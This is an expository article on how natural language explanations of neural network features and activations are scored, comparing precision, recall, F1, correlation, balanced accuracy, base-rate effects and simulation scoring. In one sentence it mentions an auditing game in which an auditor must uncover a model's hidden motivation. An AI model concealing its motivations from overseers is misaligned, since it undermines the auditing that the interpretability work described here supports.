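# Scoring natural language explanations of neural network internals for precision, specificity and usefulness

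## What is explained, and what a score should reward

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. A language model such as GPT-4 or Claude, for example, converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and then predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Anyone with access to the model can read the activations, but a list of several thousand decimals means nothing to a person, and much of interpretability research is about working out what these numbers represent. Since 2023, much of that work has used explanations in plain English, such as "this part of the network responds to legal disclaimers", written by a person or, more often, by another language model. Language models can write millions of these explanations, far more than anyone could check by eye, so researchers rely on a score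 meant to separate the good ones from the bad.

### Units and single activations

The simplest thing an explanation can describe is a neuron, which is one of the numbers a layer computes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader word "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number for each input. This includes a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. Neurons are hard to describe briefly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each thing over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent many things.

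Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $f_1(x), f_2(x), \ldots$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $f_i(x)$ is how much of that direction is present. Training lowers the reconstruction error while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. One way to keep them at zero is to penalize their size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Each direction, together with its activation, is a feature. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072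 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, so a feature can respond to something much narrower than a neuron does. One feature that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script, and no single neuron in their model does anything similar.

Researchers hope that each SAE feature has one meaning, but "one meaning" can be defined in several ways. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a unit can fire on a coherent set of inputs, have a short description, or play a single causal role in the computation, and that meeting one of these criteria does not guarantee meeting another. SAEs are also trained without English descriptions, which are added afterwards.

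A description of a unit is a claim about many inputs. For Oikarinen and colleagues it is a readable approximation to the function from input to activation, so it should convey which inputs make the unit active and which do not. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) offers a stricter reading, on which the unit activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept in the description. (There are also descriptions of what a unit causes. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, mention a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description.)

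Other methods explain a single activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a copy of a language model, the verbalizer, to write a few paragraphs about one activation vector, taken from one layer at one token of a text. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into a vector. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an NLA as replacing the learned dictionary of an SAE with ordinary English. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to supply a rhyme for the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbalizer's text for the end of that line suggested that the rhyme would be "rabbit", but it also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

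The two kinds of description need different tests. If the claim is that a feature responds to Arabic script, a tester can collect new passages with and without Arabic script and see which ones activate the feature. A claim about the model's state at the end of one line of verse implies nothing about other passages, so new passages can't test it. The tester can instead compare the claim with the vector itself, the preceding text, or what the model does afterward.

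### The explain-and-score pipeline

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for explaining individual units. GPT-4 wrote and scored a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

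Researchers first run a large body of text through the model and record where and how strongly each unit is active; Paulo and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens. They then show a language model, the explainer, a set of passages on which a unit was active, and the explainer writes a sentence about what the passages have in common. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. For a feature active on phrases like "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", the explainer wrote that the words describe movement or change, often a return or a reversal. Finally, a scorer, usually also a language model, receives the description and a different set of passages and predicts something about the unit's behaviour on them. The score measures how well those predictions agree with the recorded activations.

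The same three steps are still in use. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models each write descriptions and test the other's, using separate articles for writing and testing. A feature's test set has up to 50 passages that activate it and 50 inactive ones drawn at random. It also has up to 50 hard negatives, passages on which a similar feature is active but the tested feature is not. These resemble the activating passages closely enough that a loose description can fit them too.

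Small decisions in the second step can make descriptions too narrow or too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that built an open-source version of the pipeline, found in 2024 that an explainer shown only a feature's strongest examples writes descriptions that are too narrow to cover the weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues add that examples drawn evenly from weak to strong can produce descriptions that are too broad. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording, and found that together these changed scores more than the design of the SAE did. A score therefore depends on both the description and the particular test of it. A low score is also ambiguous, since the explainer may have missed the pattern or the unit may have no pattern that fits in a sentence.

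### One feature, four descriptions

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 passages, all in English, and a feature is active in exactly 100 of them, on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Four explainers each describe the feature. The exact description is "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'". A broad one mentions only the word "stop", which occurs in 1,000 passages, including all 100 where the feature is active. A narrow one, "'stop' after 'don't'", covers 60 of the 100. The last, "English text", matches every passage in the collection.

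The figures are imaginary, but the problem has occurred in practice. During the work of Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first on that project to notice that the explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later reported that the neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet a description covering every "stop" got a high score. EleutherAI then used a version with "don't" and "won't" to show that a description can also fail by being too narrow.

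| Description | Passages covered | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 10.0 bits |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 6.6 bits |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 60 | 100% | 60% | 10.7 bits |
| Vacuous: English text | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 100% | 0 bits |

Precision is the share of the covered passages that activate the unit, and recall is the share of the activating passages that the description covers. Gao and colleagues want explanations that are both necessary and sufficient for the unit to be active. A necessary condition has full recall and a sufficient one has full precision, so only a description that covers exactly the activating passages has both. For a text about a single activation, there are no covered passages to count, so precision is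 the share of the text's claims that are true.

Specificity here means how much a description rules out. Statisticians use the word for the true negative rate, which in this case is the share of inactive passages that the description correctly leaves out. The broad description scores 99.1% on that measure, because it leaves out 99,000 of the 99,900 inactive passages, even though it is wrong about nine in ten of the passages it covers. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for how often the context is present when the feature is active, which is recall in the sense above, and their "sensitivity" corresponds to precision. In their data, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active, so the description "Arabic script" has a recall of 81%. That figure depends on what counts as active, since it is 25% where the feature is barely on and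 98% where its activation is above 5.

### Why truth is too little to ask

"English text" is a true description of the invented feature in the sense that every passage that activates it is in English. The description is badly false under the all-and-only reading, but a person who only checks that a label fits each of a unit's strongest examples is not applying that reading. The exact, broad and vacuous descriptions all pass this check, while the narrow one, which is never wrong about a passage it covers, fails on 40 examples. This is presumably why *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, ranks a label backed only by selected activating examples as weak evidence. The survey gives more weight to correct predictions on unseen examples, both positive and negative, and reserves the top rank for descriptions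 that survive hard negatives and distinguish the feature from similar ones.

With single activations the trouble is worse, because "the model is processing text" is true of every activation a language model ever computes. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the general reason. If a statement is true of an activation, so is everything that follows from it, and by weakening a statement step by step one always arrives at something empty. A game that rewards any true statement can be won by saying nothing. Denamganaï therefore measures the informativeness of a statement $c$ as

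$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

where $\mu(c)$ is the share of cases of which $c$ is true. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each bit halves the cases that remain. Denamganaï's cases are activations, but the arithmetic carries over to units if one counts the passages a description covers. The exact description covers one passage in a thousand, and $\log_2 1000$ is about 10.0. The broad one covers one in a hundred, for 6.6 bits, and "English text" excludes nothing and gets 0. The informativeness of independent claims adds up, so a long text with many separate claims in it can carry a great deal.

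A score should not reward informativeness by itself. The narrow description, at 10.7 bits, would score higher than the exact one, and a wrong description can score higher than both. If ten passages in the collection are recipes for rye bread, "recipes for rye bread" carries 13.3 bits but has a precision of zero. Denamganaï's aim for a verbalizer, the most informative true statement, is sensible, but for a unit "true" must be read strictly. Otherwise the narrow description scores highest and leaves 40 activating passages unexplained.

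Vagueness of this sort is common, even when experts write the labels. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features of two small language models that researchers had labelled by hand and found only 235 distinct labels. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features. Picking out one feature from 722 takes about 9.5 bits. The labels supply 6.65 on average, so a reader is left with roughly seven candidates. (McCann uses bits to measure how well labels distinguish features from each other, while Denamganaï uses them to measure how many cases an explanation excludes.) The annotators had concentrated on a few grammatical themes, at least in the larger model, so the overlap is probably higher than it would be in a random sample of features. McCann expects machine-written labels to do no better but did not test any. Some pipelines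 now try to catch the worst cases through prompting. The filtering prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes an instruction for the judging model to be conservative about explanations like "things", "terms" or "important words".

Usefulness is a separate question, and it depends on the task. Someone who wants to collect the passages that activate the invented feature will read 900 irrelevant passages with the broad description and miss 40 relevant ones with the narrow description. Which is worse depends on whether avoiding unnecessary reading or finding every passage matters more. Even the exact description may be of little help to someone who wants to change the model's behaviour, because it doesn't cover how the feature affects the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat usefulness separately for the same reason. In their account, a feature can still be useful for controlling a model after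 the explanation of its role in the computation has failed.

Scoring methods test a description in different ways. In simulation scoring, the scorer guesses the unit's activation at every token, and researchers compare the guesses with the real values. In detection, the scorer sorts whole passages into activating and non-activating. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones on which the unit is active. In generation scoring, a model writes new passages from the description, and researchers count how many activate the unit. In intervention scoring, researchers change the unit while the model runs and check whether the description fits the change in output. People can also take the scorer's place and predict what the unit will do.

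For a text about one activation, reconstruction scoring measures how close the reconstructor gets to the original vector. However, Denamganaï found that a text can be used to identify its activation perfectly and still be barely usable for separating true claims about that activation from false ones. Claim checking splits the text into claims and compares each one with the source. Task-based tests measure whether an investigator does better with the text than without it. One example is the auditing game in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), where an auditor has to uncover a model's hidden motivation.

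## How the choice of statistic decides whether vagueness costs anything

A description's score depends on the statistic used to compare its predictions with the unit's recorded activations. Oikarinen and colleagues complain that papers often pick a statistic without giving a reason. On the invented "stop" feature, the broad description easily beats the narrow one under one common statistic and loses badly under another, although the feature, passages and descriptions stay the same.

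### Two lists and a statistic

NeuronEval, a framework by Oikarinen and colleagues, scores a description of a unit by comparing two vectors over the same $n$ inputs. The vector $a$ holds the unit's activation on each input. The vector $c$ holds a 1 for each input in which the described concept is present and a 0 for the others, or a probability where the labeller is unsure. The score is a statistic computed from $a$ and $c$. The framework covers 19 earlier evaluations of vision and language models. These differ in the statistic they use, the source of $c$ (a labelled dataset, human raters, a model's guesses, or the prompts behind newly generated inputs), whether the entries stand for whole inputs or for single tokens or pixels, and which inputs the tester includes.

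Checking a label against a unit's strongest examples, perhaps the most common human test, measures only recall.

If both lists contain only yes or no, each input falls into one of four groups. It can be a true positive (TP: concept present, unit active), a false positive (FP: concept present, unit silent), a false negative (FN: concept absent, unit active) or a true negative (TN: neither). The main statistics are then

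$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}\qquad\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$$\text{correlation}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where bars denote means and $\sigma$ standard deviations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. IoU, intersection over union, divides the inputs where concept and activation coincide by the inputs that have either. The two always put descriptions in the same order, since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. Correlation also works when $a$ and $c$ are graded. (All of this treats the activation as the truth and the description as the prediction. Some papers do the reverse, which swaps precision and recall.)

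Here is the invented feature again, active in 100 of 100,000 passages:

| Description | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.995 |
| Narrow | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Vacuous | 100 | 99,900 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | undefined | 0.50 |

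The narrow description scores far higher than the broad one on F1, IoU and correlation, but far lower on balanced accuracy, where the broad one is within half a percentage point of perfect. Correlation is undefined for "English text" because one of the two lists being compared never varies; in practice one would count it as zero.

Balanced accuracy penalizes a completely empty description, which scores 0.50, the same as guessing, but it hardly penalizes lesser degrees of vagueness. A description with full recall scores higher than the narrow one, which is never wrong about a passage it covers, until it covers about 40,000 passages, or 40% of the collection.

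Plain accuracy, the share of all inputs on which the two lists agree, is worse still. "Recipes for rye bread", which covers ten passages and none of the active ones, scores 99.89%, while the broad description, which covers every active passage, scores 99.10%. In both cases, nearly all of the agreement comes from passages that the description doesn't cover and the feature isn't active on.

### Why the ranking flips when a unit is rare

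The broad description is wrong about 900 of the 99,900 silent passages, a false positive rate of only 0.9%. But there are 999 silent passages for every active one, so a small share of the silent passages outnumbers all of the active ones. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, a paper about models that predict the activity of chemical compounds, write all four counts in terms of recall, the false positive rate and the base rate, meaning the share of inputs that are positive. With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for the base rate, precision becomes

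$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

while balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+r-f)$, with no base rate in it. For the broad description $r=1$ and $f=0.009$. Holding those two fixed and changing only how rare the feature is gives:

| Base rate | Broad: precision | Broad: F1 | Broad: correlation | Broad: balanced accuracy | Narrow: F1 | Narrow: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
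| 50% | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

For a feature active on half of all passages, every statistic here scores the broad description higher. This is reasonable, because the broad description makes very few mistakes relative to what it gets right. F1 and correlation score the narrow description higher once the base rate falls below about 1.3%, but balanced accuracy favors the broad one at every base rate. Guesné and colleagues show that balanced accuracy equals the accuracy measured on a test set that is half positive. For a feature active on 0.1% of passages, such a test set makes the feature five hundred times more common than it is.

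A base rate of 0.1% is not unusual. Each class in ImageNet, the standard image collection, makes up 0.1% of the images, and the Arabic script in the earlier example made up 0.13% of tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data meant to be realistic, uses features with base firing probabilities from 0.05% to 40%. Gao and colleagues add that the "don't stop" kind of failure becomes more severe as SAEs grow, because the features get sparser and more specific. The statistics that penalize vagueness too little therefore penalize it least in the largest SAEs.

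### Two tests for a statistic

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests that show whether a statistic has this weakness or its opposite. Both start from a unit and a concept assumed to describe it correctly. In the missing-labels test, each input that has the concept loses its label with probability one half, which simulates a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, random inputs gain the label until roughly twice as many have it, which simulates a description that is too broad. A good statistic should give a lower score in both cases. A statistic passes a test if its score drops by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

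They ran both tests on 18 statistics, using real units in eight settings. The units included hidden and output units of image classifiers, units trained to detect bird attributes such as wing colour, and output units of two GPT-2 models that predict particular tokens. They also simulated ideal units, which are active exactly when the concept is present, for concepts with base rates from about 50% down to 0.01%.

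Several of the statistics need a word of explanation. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random active input has a higher value in $c$ than a random silent one, with ties counting half. For a yes-or-no description it equals balanced accuracy. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) lowers the cut-off on $c$ step by step and averages the precision, weighting each step by the recall it adds. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means, and Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values. Mean activation difference is the average activation where the concept is present minus the average where it is absent. Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) rewards a concept for being present on active inputs and subtracts an adjustable penalty for being common. The "inverse" versions treat the concept as the truth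 and the unit as the prediction. These are the averages over real units:

| Statistic | Drops when labels are missing | Drops when labels are added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | too kind to broad |
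| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | too kind to broad |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | too kind to broad |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | too kind to broad |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | too kind to narrow |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | too kind to narrow |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | too kind to narrow |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | too kind to narrow |
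| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fails both |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | fails both |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | depends on settings |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | fails only on common, simulated units |

In the simulations, most failures occur because the units are rarely active. When an ideal unit has base rate $\pi$ and the number of positive labels doubles, recall stays at 1 and the false positive rate rises from zero to $\pi/(1-\pi)$. Balanced accuracy falls by half that amount. At a base rate of 0.1% the drop is 0.0005, too small for the test to count, whereas F1 falls by a third at every base rate. For units active on more than a tenth of inputs, the extra labels change nearly every statistic except recall by enough to count.

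Combining a statistic that doesn't penalize vagueness with one that doesn't penalize narrowness often gives a statistic that penalizes both. F1 does this with precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tried other pairs and found that the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and its inverse also passes. For the invented feature, that mean is 0.71 for the broad description and 0.89 for the narrow one. F1 ranks the two in the same order, but with a much larger gap.

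Scoring methods built for language models show the same two tendencies. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a score based on newly written examples tends to be high for slightly narrow descriptions, while detection and fuzzing tend to favour slightly broad ones.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that a reliable statistic must pass the tests, but that passing is not enough to make it reliable. The tests catch only two faults, and cosine similarity passes despite a serious third one. Adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute units changes nothing that matters about them, yet it left cosine similarity almost entirely unable to match units with their correct descriptions. This happens because cosine similarity gives a unit with a high average activation a high score for any concept that is nearly always present. Correlation subtracts the averages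 first, so the added 1 doesn't affect it, which is why they recommend it instead.

Some individual results are also weaker than the averages. F1 dropped for only 56.8% of one place classifier's output units when labels were missing, well below the pass mark.

Adding labels at random may not reflect how real descriptions go wrong. Calling a dog unit "animal", for example, adds cats and horses, not an arbitrary selection of photographs. To check whether this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random labels with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They call the results essentially identical. The same statistics do pass, but some of the numbers changed a lot. With random extra labels, the test detected a drop in balanced accuracy on none of the 1,000 ImageNet class units. With real broader categories, it detected one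 on 64.5% of them, probably because a real category often more than doubles the number of labelled inputs. These drops can be too small to matter when comparing descriptions. Going from one ImageNet class to a category of four, for example, lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.0015.

Their other experiment tests more directly whether a statistic picks the right description. It uses units whose meaning is known, mostly output units, such as the one for a particular class. For every unit they score the correct description and many wrong ones, then use the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how consistently the correct pairs of unit and description score above the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means every correct pair outscored every incorrect pair, and random guessing gives roughly 0. Averaged over ten settings, correlation came first with 0.877, followed by cosine similarity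 (0.867), AUPRC (0.841) and F1 (0.814).

Precision, which fails the missing-labels test, was close behind F1 at 0.804, and balanced accuracy reached 0.798. Although these scores are close, the individual settings suggest that the sanity tests matter in practice. A statistic that ignores vagueness works well only when none of the candidate descriptions is vague. When the 1,000 ImageNet classes are the only units and candidate descriptions, recall scores 0.999, because the wrong answers are other classes and seldom fit at all. When 400 broader categories are added to both the units and the candidates, recall falls to 0.083 and balanced accuracy falls from 0.999 to 0.746, while correlation still scores 0.940.

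However, these output units may not be typical. They have a clear meaning because they were trained to have one, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may differ systematically. The researchers are more confident in the sanity tests, because the arithmetic of rare units does not depend on the kind of model or data.

### What top-and-random sampling does to a correlation

Correlation passes both tests when it covers the whole collection, but collecting $c$ for every input is expensive, especially if a large language model has to predict every activation. Bills and colleagues, and later Bricken and colleagues, used top-and-random sampling to keep the cost down. For their version of it, Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activate a unit most and 25 from the whole collection. The share of units on which correlation notices extra labels fell from 99.9% to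 60.3%, and its result on the units with known meanings fell from 0.877 to 0.661. (The second drop may owe something to the tiny sample as well as to the way of choosing it.)

If a test set has 25 of the invented feature's active passages and 25 random ones, the broad description loses points only when the random passages include a harmless "stop", as in "bus stop". Such passages make up 0.9% of the collection, so about four draws out of five contain none, and the broad description gets a perfect correlation of 1. The narrow description misses about ten of the 25 active passages every time. This sampling moves the feature from the bottom row of the base-rate table to the top. On a test set that is half active, the expected correlation is 0.99 for the broad description and 0.65 for the narrow one, compared with 0.31 and 0.77 in the full collection.

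EleutherAI also describes simulation scoring, for which Bills and colleagues used this sampling, as biased toward recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think the sampling also explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found low F1 scores for descriptions that Bills and colleagues had scored very highly. A similar practice continued in July 2026, when van der Ben and colleagues scored detection as the AUC between a feature's strongest examples and random negatives. AUC penalizes vagueness only lightly, and random negatives seldom expose it. Hard negatives help by putting the "bus stop" passages into the test on purpose.

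A tester can in principle correct for oversampling active inputs by weighting each input by its share of the collection divided by its chance of selection. In the sample above, each active passage would then stand for 4 passages and each silent one for about 4,000. This weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate erratic. The broad description's true precision is 0.10, but the estimate is 1 if the sample contains no harmless "stop" and 0.02 if it contains one.

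A better choice of inputs reduces the problem. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of image models, used a model that takes little compute to estimate where the concept is present. It then sampled mostly inputs for which the estimate and the activation together would contribute most to the correlation, and used weights to correct for the uneven sampling. This reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. It is harder to say in advance how many labels a given unit needs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) mainly derives error bounds for yes-or-no activations. For correlation and AUPRC it relies on experiments, because a formula for how fast they converge is difficult to derive.

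### Should a score depend on the base rate at all?

Outside interpretability, many people regard dependence on the base rate as a defect. Guesné and colleagues give an example in which a model's recall rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and its true negative rate from 0.85 to 0.89, but its correlation falls from 0.520 to 0.377, only because positives went from 60% of the test set to 90%. They recommend recalculating every statistic as if half the cases were positive. *ESR Essentials*, guidance on performance metrics from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, also warns that precision, accuracy and F1 shift with the base rate. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common belief that AUPRC is always better than AUC when positives are rare, and argues that dependence on the base rate is desirable in some contexts but not others.

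Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) disagree with Guesné and colleagues and defend correlation in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between two yes-or-no lists, and it is high only if the results are good for all four groups of inputs.

For descriptions of units, much of this disagreement disappears once the comparison is specified. Rival descriptions of the same unit on the same text share a base rate, so a shift in the base rate cannot distort their ranking. Balancing the test set would also hide a broad description's false alarms from anyone who wants to use that description to search the real collection.

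The objection is stronger when researchers compare different units or average scores over a whole SAE. A description with full recall and a false positive rate of 0.9% gets an F1 of 0.69 if its feature has a base rate of 1%, but 0.18 if the base rate is 0.1%. An SAE with rarer features could then look worse explained even though its descriptions are wrong equally often on silent inputs. Publishing the base rates next to the scores would let a reader see this. For statistics that need yes-or-no activations, the base rate also depends on where the tester draws the line between active and silent. Gao and colleagues note that such statistics also ignore how strongly a unit fires.

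The statistics that penalize vagueness are very sensitive to mistakes in $c$. Crowd workers in the study of image models gave the wrong label 13% of the time. Even a much more accurate scorer can distort these statistics if the unit is rarely active. Suppose a scorer misjudges one passage in a hundred. Given the exact description of the invented feature, it correctly marks 99 of the active passages but also marks 999 silent ones, so the measured precision is 0.09. With the broad description, the measured precision is 0.05. The exact description still ranks first, but the scores no longer show that it is perfect and the broad one isn't.

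## Predicting activations token by token: simulation scoring

In simulation scoring, a scorer called the simulator uses the explanation to predict the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls this the most widespread automated way to evaluate descriptions. Nearly all simulation scoring goes back to Bills and colleagues.

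### From a description to a number

In their version, GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. As explainer, it was given five of the excerpts that most strongly activated a neuron, each 64 tokens long, with a number beside every token. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), they got these numbers by setting negative activations to zero, scaling the rest linearly to run from 0 to 10, and rounding to integers. GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to.

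As simulator, GPT-4 got the phrase and new text without the numbers. The prompt explained the scale, mentioned that most activations are 0, and gave a few worked examples from other neurons. The simplest way to continue would be to let the model write a number after each token, but that is slow, and an early mistake could influence later guesses. The all-at-once version avoids both problems. The prompt lists every token of the passage with the word "unknown" beside it, and the model generates nothing. A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position of its input, including the positions just before each "unknown". The researchers read off the probabilities that the model gave to the numbers 0 to 10 there and took their average:

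$$\hat a_t=\frac{\sum_{v=0}^{10} v\,p_t(v)}{\sum_{v=0}^{10} p_t(v)}$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of the number $v$ beside token $t$. Suppose that beside "stop" the model gives 0.5 to "8", 0.2 to "10", 0.1 to "0" and the remaining 0.2 to words. The three numbers have a total probability of 0.8, so the prediction is $(0.5\times 8+0.2\times 10)/0.8=7.5$. An unsure simulator can therefore predict a middling value without ever having to pick a number.

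The token-by-token version uses a separate prompt for each token. The prompt contains the passage up to that token, repeats the token, and ends where its activation should go. The model generates one token, and the same average gives the prediction. This is a more natural task for a language model, but a 64-token passage takes 64 prompts instead of one. In both versions the simulator sees only the text so far, and a GPT-2 neuron can respond only to that text too. The restriction seems to matter little. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), hiding the later text from a simulator that normally reads whole passages changed the mean score on 100 neurons only from 0.185 to 0.182.

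The survey's objection that the scale from 0 to 10 loses detail is true of the activations shown to the explainer. The predictions, however, can fall between whole numbers, and the scoring step compares them with the raw activations.

Because the predictions are on a different scale from the neuron's activations, the original method calibrates them by fitting a straight line from predicted to true values. This doesn't change the score because, as Chen notes, correlation stays the same when the predictions are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. A curved adjustment would generally change it. Calibration matters only for uses that need the predicted activations themselves, such as putting them back into the model. The correlation is calculated over all tokens from all test passages together, so the score depends on how well the simulator distinguishes active passages from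 inactive ones as well as how well it finds the right token within a passage.

### The results of 2023

Bills and colleagues explained neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The average score was 0.151, and about a thousand descriptions, roughly 0.3% of the total, reached 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 means that the predictions account for 64% of the variance in a neuron's activations on the test passages, which fits OpenAI's statement that these descriptions cover most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". OpenAI also said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

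Scores were lower in later layers. They also fell sharply when the explained model was larger, according to Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) summary in *Automated Interpretability*. The average score rose slowly with stronger explainers, though GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanation also raised scores.

One experiment suggests that explanations of neurons scored poorly in large part because the neurons themselves were hard to explain. The researchers started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it, and then held the simulated activations fixed while adjusting the direction to correlate better with them. They repeated these two steps. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because this procedure changes the direction to suit the explanation, the score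 no longer measures how well an explanation fits a pre-existing unit. But it does show that the layer contains directions GPT-4 can describe well enough to predict their activations.

### Putting the predictions back into the model

A correlation treats an error of a given size the same wherever it occurs, even if it makes no difference to what the model does. Bills and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, ablation scoring. They run the model on a text, overwrite the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, and see how far the model's next-token probabilities move. For comparison they overwrite the neuron with its average value, which removes whatever information it carried:

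$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ the simulated activations and $\mu$ the neuron's mean activation. AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, averaged over the tokens. A score of 1 means the output is the same as with the real neuron, and 0 means the simulation is no better than using the mean. Scores can also be negative.

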